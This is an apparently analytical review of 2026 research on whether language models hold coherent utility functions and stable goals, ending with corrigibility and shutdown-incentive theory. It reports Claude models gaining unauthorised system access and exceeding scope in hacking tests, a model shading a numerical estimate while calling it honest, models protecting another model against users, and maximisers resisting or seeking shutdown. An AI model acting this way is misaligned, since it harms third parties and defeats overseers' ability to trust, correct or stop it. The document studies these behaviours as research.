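The test is strict. If a model chooses the seven versions 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20, its curve fails because the model chose the fifth version one time fewer than the fourth. Ajayi and colleagues also used a looser measure, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction and calculates how much of the variation it captures. In this example, that curve would replace the 10 and the 9 with 9.5 each and score 0.997 out of 1. The average over all models was 0.93, so their choices mostly followed a trend but often reversed direction.

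A rough calculation makes the two sets of findings look less contradictory. Each curve has six steps between neighbouring versions and fails if any of them is a dip. If dips occurred at random, about 8% of steps would have to be dips for 59.5% of curves to pass. The fitted utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* got a similar share of choices wrong, about 6%. Errors at this rate do little harm to a fit over hundreds of outcomes, but they would make many curves fail. The comparison is loose because the models and outcomes were different.

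The dips are still real contradictions. Models chose the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when asked to compare them directly. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its curves passed. It could evidently rank two generators side by side, but its choices didn't reliably reflect that ranking when it compared each one with a kayak. Ajayi and colleagues accept that some neighbouring versions may be too similar to tell apart, in which case a dip would reflect a flaw in the test.

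A flat curve also passes, which complicates the ranking of models. If a model chooses the outcome every time, however bad the version, its curve never dips. Always choosing it is reasonable if the alternative is much worse, but a model can also pass by ignoring the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58.0%. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, only 25.3% of curves passed, but 86.1% had a significant trend.

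Pass rates in the GPT-5.4 family rose with reasoning but not steadily with size:

| Size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning, scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models tested with and without it, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale. They add that companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The smallest models in Mazeika and colleagues' trend had only half a billion parameters, so part of the trend may come from very small models failing to handle the question.

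### Choosing between gambles

When Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to a model's choices, the gap between two outcomes' utilities depends on how reliably the model chooses one over the other. The VNM theorem instead bases the gap on which gambles the agent would accept. These measures can differ. For example, someone may choose $11 over $10 every time without caring much about the extra dollar.

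The researchers therefore included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average for the individual candidates. This is better evidence for expected utility than the ranking is, though the agreement was not exact.

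Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four VNM axioms one at a time:

- Completeness: they asked each question twice with the options swapped. A model failed if its choice depended on the order or if it called the options incomparable, but it could answer "Indifferent".
- Transitivity: they asked about three options in pairs and looked for cycles. In one case the options were telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death.
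- Continuity: they offered a certain $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- Independence: they asked for a choice between two lotteries, then mixed the same third lottery into both and asked again.

Models' choices satisfied the axioms more often when the models reasoned before answering. In other tasks that didn't specify a goal, reasoning models still tended to choose the option with the higher expected value.

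But in the continuity and independence tests, the researchers told the models to maximise their money. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow this instruction and do the arithmetic, not that its own preferences satisfy the axioms. One independence question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who wants more money will choose the chance of $30. Allais's gambles are a harder test because one of the options is certain, which leads people to make choices that violate independence.

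Tak and colleagues also found that most models strongly preferred known odds. When red paid the prize, these models nearly always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Savage's theory applies to this choice, rather than the VNM axioms. The choice alone doesn't violate Savage's theory, since a model might believe that the second urn contains fewer red balls. To test for a violation, researchers would have to ask again with black as the winning colour. If a model strictly preferred the first urn both times, no single set of probabilities would fit its choices.

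### Reading preferences from a model's scores

To produce a token, a language model first scores every token it could produce, and higher scores make a token more likely. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities is mathematically equivalent to a standard model of human choice, in which people maximise utility plus a random error. They therefore treat the scores for the tokens "A" and "B" as utilities. This works for any model that uses the rule, however erratic its choices, so by itself it is as uninformative as the utility function that fits Shah's twitching robot.

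They tested 12 models on investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. After they corrected for the order of the options, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk in every case tested. The share of transitive choices ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for several others.

The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that is plainly worse shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the VNM independence axiom. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no change, though a model can violate the condition without reversing its choice. Most models also strongly favoured the option in one position when the two portfolios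 were identical.

Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk in one number, β, by fitting the utility function μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is now the expected return and σ the standard deviation. Every model was averse to risk, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3, so two models can both be consistent and still invest the same person's money differently. For Qwen 3, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has a higher utility than one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% (7.0 against 4.6). For Ministral 3, the second portfolio has the higher utility (3.6 against −1.0).

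### Betting against a model

Maximising expected utility also requires coherent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a share rises by more than 5%, a 50% chance that it rises by less, and a 70% chance that it rises at all. A trader sells the model a $1 bet on each of the first two events, for 30 and 50 cents, and buys a $1 bet on the third for 70 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever the share does.

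Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence of this kind. It was greater when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it about tenfold. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) describes 2025 work in which Chadwick and colleagues constructed both bets of this kind and money pumps to exploit language models. So the losing situations that the coherence argument describes exist for these models, although, as Bales pointed out, someone still has to set them up.

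### Asking in a different way

A language model that helps a user choose flights might estimate what each flight is worth to the user, or compare two flights directly. If both answers come from one utility function, they should agree. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $450 for one that costs $380. The first flight then leaves the user $100 better off and the second $70, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model compares the flights directly and judges that the second could cost $20 more and still match the first, the two methods differ by $50 and recommend different flights.

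*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 comparisons like this for each of six models, using flights, apartments and hotels. The researchers asked every question 15 times to average out random variation. The two methods gave significantly different answers in 41.7% of comparisons for the most consistent model and 87.5% for the least. The answers clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the researchers fitted the best possible set of dollar values to all the answers, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

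The models were judging the preferences of a user described in the prompt, so these results don't directly concern any preferences of their own. The values people give also change with the wording of the question, and Ford and colleagues didn't test whether the models' values change more. But their results do show that a utility function fitted to one kind of question can give wrong predictions for another.

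### What a good fit shows

These fits could have failed, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and checked the predictions against choices they had held back. A good fit therefore shows that a model can approximately be represented as a maximiser, at least for that list of outcomes and that kind of question. Andrews explains that if a model's answers satisfy the right axioms, no further test of the same answers can show that they are irrational. Answers to new questions could still violate the axioms. However, no finite set of answers can violate some axioms, such as continuity.

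An easy test can also make a weak model look consistent. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at varying prices. The model's choices scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means they fit some utility function. Andrews suggests that richer sets of choices would make a harder test.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The activity therefore contains information about utility, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's plans.

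One model can also yield several utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities from its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those from its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those from its answers as Donald Trump. When Tak and colleagues told a model to act as if it were afraid, it refused almost every gamble. A fitted utility function may therefore describe the character a model is playing. Andrews recommends testing for consistency within one role at a time.

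The improvement with scale seems to support the claim that capable systems become more like VNM maximisers. But the coherence argument says this happens because inconsistency leads to losses, and it gives no reason for different systems to end up with the same preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities did become more alike, and they suspect the cause is the similar text the models learned from. If so, larger models may be more consistent mainly because they have learned more about what people value, without any pressure to avoid losses.

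Choices that fit a utility function at one time may still be inconsistent over time. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.1n if it must wait n months. It takes $1,000 now over $1,200 in three months, which it values at $923. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at $455 and $480 and prefers the $1,200. If it applies the same curve again when the year is up, it will prefer the $1,000, so a trader could charge it a small fee each time it switches.

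The fitted utilities also reveal preferences that models may deny when asked directly. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Larger models generally gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. This resembles the goal protection Omohundro predicted, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the models actively resist such changes.

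## Whether AI systems act on stable goals

A fitted utility function describes how a model answers when someone asks it to choose. If it also describes the model's goals, it should predict how hard the model works in other situations, how it fails, and whether it continues when something blocks it. Researchers tested each of these predictions in 2026, with mixed results.

### Working for a preferred outcome

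In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility function to each of seven models' choices, then had the models write texts for a competition. The prompt said that if a text won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote two versions of every text, one for a prize from the top third of its own ranking and one for a prize from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then chose the better version without seeing either prize.

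The texts were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. Each of the 28 combinations of model and task had 300 pairs, for a total of 8,400. Excluding ties, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the writing in any of the combinations.

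This would mean little if the models couldn't vary the quality of their writing, or if the judges couldn't notice. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran the same competition with other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the judges chose the version named first:

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
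| Request for maximum effort or no request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

A plain request for effort reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. Length may explain some of the improvement, since the request made the incident reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But the request also made the translations more fluent. A harmful prize made the writing worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

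An expected utility maximiser could also produce a result near 50% if effort had no downside for it, because it would then do its best for any prize it valued at all. But in that case, asking it for effort couldn't improve its writing. Texts written after a request for effort had easily beaten texts from the ordinary prompt, while texts written for preferred outcomes beat the ordinary ones only 48.6% of the time. So the models were not doing their best. If effort does have a downside for a model, it should try harder for a prize that it ranks higher, and the models didn't do that either.

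Widening the gap between the two prizes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The models wrote no better for a prize of 1,000 human lives than for no prize.

The experiment could have missed small effects, so one or two models could have a modest tendency to work harder for prizes they prefer. With 300 pairs per combination and a correction for running 28 tests, a preferred prize had to win about 59% of the time for the effect to count as reliable. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost.

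A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study, suggested that the models may not have believed the prizes were real. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The second reply is stronger, because training against harmful requests could make a model react to harmful words whether or not it believes them.

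The method also works only where a model normally does less than its best. Ackerman first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where even a very strong appeal for effort didn't raise the scores. On such tasks a prize could reveal a preference only by making a model do worse. A prize may have had that effect once in the writing tasks. Writing for the preferred prize won significantly more often only when the prizes were political policies and the gap between them was largest. Ackerman thinks the models wrote worse for policies they ranked low, much as they did for harmful projects.

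Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern, even when they look misaligned. That is reasonable if the worry is that a model will put effort into bringing about outcomes it ranks highly, but a preference can do harm in other ways.

### Preferences that tilt a judgement

A model asked for advice has to choose between options, and it can favour the one it prefers without any extra effort. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The ranking implied by this advice was nearly the same as the first, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. When the models had to divide $100,000 among 36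 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

Nobody had told the models to follow their own preferences, although the prompt called the decision subjective, which may have encouraged them to. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are very similar questions. The high correlations show that a model's judgement is stable across conversations, but they are weaker evidence that the model is trying to get money to anyone.

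Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models' preferences affected their performance. A user asked for help with reading-comprehension questions and said that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. For one of the two models with a positive effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Preferences made no detectable difference on longer tasks that required software tools, but the researchers tried only ten recipients there and could easily have missed an effect this small.

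They suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may overwhelm their preferences, which could then reappear where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be associations picked up from text, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to drive action. Slama and colleagues think their own results probably reflect such associations, but they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and didn't test whether a model would plan to advance a preference or hide it.

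Other experiments have found that preferences do affect models' behaviour. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one if it was below, or the reverse. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. In its reasoning, the model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, then 36 million, while repeatedly describing it as honest.

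This looks more like pursuing an outcome than anything the writers did in the writing competition. That may be because changing one number was enough to secure the donation, while the writers had no information about how to win. The bet also set a good cause against a bad one, so it resembles the test with harmful prizes more than the test with high- and low-ranked prizes.

Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two outings for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's choices correlated at about 0.8 with how much it said it liked each activity. When the models had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was close to zero for all of them, although a system determined to get its favourite could have flipped again or misreported the result. But when the tool gave only the current time, which a model had to convert into a choice itself, most models still favoured the activity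 they liked. The models' preferences seem to determine choices that the instructions leave open, but to have little effect when something else, such as a coin flip, determines them.

In an exploratory experiment, the researchers told models to send money to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counted how often each model tried. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So preferences sometimes affect effort. But Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient themselves, even though the recipients they chose were also among those the researchers had assigned. A utility function over who gets the money can't explain that, because the money would have gone to the same recipients.

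In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose, which is a more serious choice than naming a favourite. The models preferred, for example, explaining a concept to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to poorly written ones. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which agrees with the earlier findings on outcomes. But the models chose only from what the researchers offered. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would have to see it seek out the work it prefers when nobody offers a choice.

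Preferences fitted in one setting can also fail to predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to questions and uses them to predict what the models do in games with a partner. The comparison uses only the final round, which has no later moves, so a difference can't come from how far ahead a model plans. The predictions still differed from the results, most consistently in how much money the model itself ended up with.

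### Failing the same way each time

If a system is competently pursuing the wrong goal, we would expect many of its failures to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

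Error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence = variance / error

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0. A model whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

The score doesn't measure how large the errors are. Suppose two models estimate a length. The first model's estimates are 0.3 metres too high on average, with a typical scatter of 0.1 metres. The second model's are 0.01 metres too high on average, with a typical scatter of 0.03 metres.

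| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

The second model's total error is a hundred times smaller than the first's, and even its scatter is smaller. It scores 0.9 because it has almost no bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested models current in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. On every task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on hard questions they were as incoherent as smaller models' errors, and sometimes more so.

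Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for.

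Question difficulty may be a simpler explanation for the finding about long reasoning. Hard questions take longer, and a model that doesn't know the answer will tend to guess, so long reasoning and scattered errors would occur together without either causing the other.

Hägele and colleagues found that when a model happened to reason for longer than its median on a given problem, its error incoherence rose sharply. Because this compares attempts at the same problem, the problem's difficulty can't fully explain the rise. But a model that gets confused on one attempt will probably also reason for longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly, so long reasoning seems to be more a symptom of incoherence than a cause. If so, more capable models may fail less erratically on today's long tasks, and whether their failures become more erratic overall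 will depend on how quickly people give them harder tasks.

### What the ratio leaves out

The paper and its accompanying blog post originally used the plain word "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense. By the paper's definition, a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to everything. A model whose errors are tiny but come almost entirely from variance is extremely incoherent, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue goals against our interests.

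RobertM also thought the paper emphasised the wrong results. Its abstract said that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but in most experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. RobertM accepted that the paper could have reported an effect of task length, but did not accept that its results could be extended to superintelligent systems.

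The theoretical case for expecting accidents is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule, and very few such systems move steadily towards a goal. RobertM replied with an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is that systems that produce grammatical English are also extremely rare among all possible systems, but training finds them because it searches for them. This is a good answer, and for the same reason, counting possible goals can't tell us which goals a trained system will have.

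One of the paper's authors replied in the comments, agreed with some of the criticism and promised a revision. The author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the paper hadn't studied how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt resemble each other. Similarity within an attempt may matter most for goals. If an agent makes ten mistakes in one long task and all ten give it more access to a server, we have reason to suspect a goal, even if it makes no such mistakes on the next attempt.

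The revised post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. It now calls the results "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence". It also acknowledges that the method needs a known correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. But a caption still says that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent in their errors.

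A system can vary its answers while pursuing the same goal, as a chess program does when it picks at random between two winning moves. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, and the measure could miss a model that sabotaged its work at unpredictable moments to avoid being noticed, because its errors would be scattered even though they all served one plan.

A commenter on RobertM's post distinguished two senses of "coherence". The first is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well those same parts could. The second is the ability to direct many parts towards a task over a long time. Google is probably less coherent in the first sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more. If AI systems became less coherent in the first sense as they grew more capable, that would be evidence against the prediction that they will become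 VNM maximisers, which waste nothing. It would be only weak evidence that the risk is low, because the risk depends much more on the second sense.

### Agents that work around obstacles

Evidence about the second sense comes from the behaviour of AI agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it shouldn't have on real websites and servers. The company judged that these cases had minimal impact. In some of them, the model got round a restriction on data it needed for its task, as a goal-directed system would.

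More serious incidents happened during tests of Claude models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were falsely told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so a mistaken belief may partly explain their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security, and also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On that account, the models were pursuing their assigned task, and the company doesn't suggest that they had a further aim.

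The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four. That suggests such behaviour is rare, though the model probably had no opportunity for it in most of the transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, deliberately allowing internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs that begin the same way can soon lead to different situations. In the other 34 runs, the model may have stopped at a limit or may never have reached one, so the 21% rate does not by itself show that the model had no stable goal.

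These runs also show a limitation of error incoherence, which is that it makes any rare failure look like an accident, even if the model acted purposefully each time. If going out of scope counts as 1 and staying within it as 0, the correct value is always 0. When a share p of runs fail, the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is p. Error incoherence is therefore 1 − p, which here is 34/43, or 0.79. A failure in 1% of runs would score 0.99.

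Goal pursuit is easier to study in simple environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in grids from 7 to 15 squares wide. The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, and it behaved less consistently when it was far from the goal. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which suggests that it was responding to the task and that the particular layout mattered little.

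The model could also pursue a means to its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. A maximiser could also choose that route, since it required no extra moves, but a maximiser whose only goal was to reach the goal square wouldn't make extra moves towards a useless key. As with the cheese in the maze experiments, seeing a familiar object seems to have made the model pursue it.

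Arghal and colleagues could also partly reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, along with several of the model's next moves. After the model had reasoned, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. Like the Sokoban network's plans, this supports the claim that the model pursues a goal but doesn't show whether it computes a utility function.

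### From one task to a lasting goal

In the grid experiments, the goal came from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues mention 2025 work by Everitt and colleagues, who found that a model's tendency to use its abilities fully in pursuit of a goal carries over from one task to another. A model may therefore be fairly stable in how hard it tries at the tasks it is given, but this doesn't show that it has a stable goal.

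Suppose a user asks an AI agent on Monday to book a flight. The airline's website fails, so the agent tries a travel agency, then another airline, and gets a ticket. On Tuesday the user asks it to cancel the ticket, and it is just as persistent. Someone who had seen only Monday's work might infer a utility function that ranks having a ticket highest, but the agent's behaviour on Tuesday would refute that.

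We could still describe the agent as having one lasting utility function if that function assigned a utility of 1 to completing whatever its user most recently asked for. This function is less empty than the one that fits Shah's twitching robot, because it predicts that the agent will do nothing between tasks and won't protect Monday's ticket on Tuesday. If the agent's utility depends only on the current task, it also has no reason to influence which task comes next. It might still resist an interruption halfway through a task, like the model that kept administrators off its server. But most of the long-range behaviour that Omohundro expected, such as gathering resources for the distant future, would not follow.

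An agent with a lasting goal over outcomes would favour the same outcome in unrelated tasks, keep working towards it after the instruction had expired, and sometimes accept worse results on its assigned task to get it. The writing competition tested for the first of these signs and didn't find it, while the experiments with bets and failed payments found traces of it. There is some evidence of the third from test cases Anthropic built, in which models act on a motive of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Persistence on an assigned task can't explain this, but a motive that appears in one invented scenario may be absent from the next, as it would be if the model were playing a different character. To show that the goal is lasting, researchers would need to find the same motive in scenarios that have little else in common.

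The incidents in the hacking tests show that a system can do real harm by pursuing one narrow task, without a lasting goal. A lasting goal would matter more for dangers that build up over time. For example, a model might behave well during testing because it expects a better opportunity later, but it would have no reason to wait if it did each new task for its own sake.

How long a goal lasts may also depend on the job. An agent that books a flight finishes within minutes. If a company has an agent run its warehouses for three years, using notes to carry its plans from one session to the next, then "finish the current task" becomes a three-year goal. This agent could have the same preferences as the one that books flights and still have much more reason to gather resources, plan ahead and avoid being switched off.

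## What the choice of model changes in designing AI that accepts shutdown

The operators of the agent that runs a company's warehouses need it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, so that they can switch it off if it starts doing harm. Designers who treat it as a VNM maximiser face a different problem from designers who think its preferences could have gaps.

### Shutdown as one more outcome

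Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked on the problem for expected utility maximisers. Yudkowsky was one of the four authors, and three of them were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function covers normal work, another rewards shutting down, and the button determines which of them applies. They looked for a way to combine the two so that the agent would:

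- shut down if the programmers press the button
- not try to prevent them from pressing it
- not press it itself or try to get them to press it
- build other machines only if those machines also obey the button
- otherwise do its normal work as well as it can.

The second and third requirements pull against each other, because a maximiser treats shutdown as an outcome with a utility like any other. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutdown is worth s, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By neglecting its work slightly, which lowers the value of the work to 9.99, the agent can change that chance to 10% or to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

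Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5s

Make pressing less likely: 0.9 × 9.99 + 0.1s

Make pressing more likely: 0.1 × 9.99 + 0.9s

| Utility of shutdown (s) | Leave it alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9.950 | 9.981 | 9.909 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 9.991 | 9.999 |
| 10.1 | 10.050 | 10.001 | 10.089 |

The agent resists shutdown when s is 9.9 and seeks it when s is 10.1. It leaves the button alone only if s is between about 9.978 and 10.003. If interfering reduced its utility by 1 instead of 0.01, that range would widen to between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent will give up some utility to prevent shutdown if the value of shutdown is low enough, and to bring it about if the value is high enough. Seeking shutdown can be dangerous too, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something terrible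 to get the programmers to press it.

Setting s to exactly 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If it finds a better way of working and normal work becomes worth 11, it will start to resist shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had a technique called utility indifference, which keeps the balance by adding a correction to the utility of shutdown. The agent then always expects the same utility whether or not the programmers press the button, so it won't give up any of its work to make a press more or less likely. But it also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, which causes two further problems.

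One problem concerns machines the agent helps build. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however bad it would be for the machinery to keep running.

The other problem is that the agent has an incentive to make sure the button is pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. Building the arm therefore raises its expected utility from 5 to 10, so it builds the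 arm. In a more realistic setting, an agent like this might commit itself to causing damage whenever things go badly, to make sure that someone shuts it down.

Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. They thought this would only make the agent look for tricks that the penalties didn't cover, and compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. But they didn't prove that no maximiser can accept shutdown, and Byrnes's paperclip AI is one that does, as long as it wouldn't gain too much by disabling its switch. The difficulty is writing such a utility function without loopholes and getting it into a machine.

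### Dropping completeness

Thornley later proved a similar theorem, and noticed that both theorems assume complete preferences. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, a slight improvement to either makes the agent prefer it. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between them, it can still lack a preference after such an improvement. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything the agent does and everything that happens to it until it shuts down. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", so the agent still prefers some trajectories to others of the same length. Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses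 between them at random.

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be useless. Thornley replies that in the real world, a competent agent never chooses between fixed lengths of time before shutdown. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, and its actions change only the odds. He adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, and he expects competent agents to satisfy it. For example, someone who likes five ice cream flavours equally won't bribe the shop to rig the wheel that picks one. From these conditions he proves that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths, a property he calls Neutrality.

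His example is an AI that only wants paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

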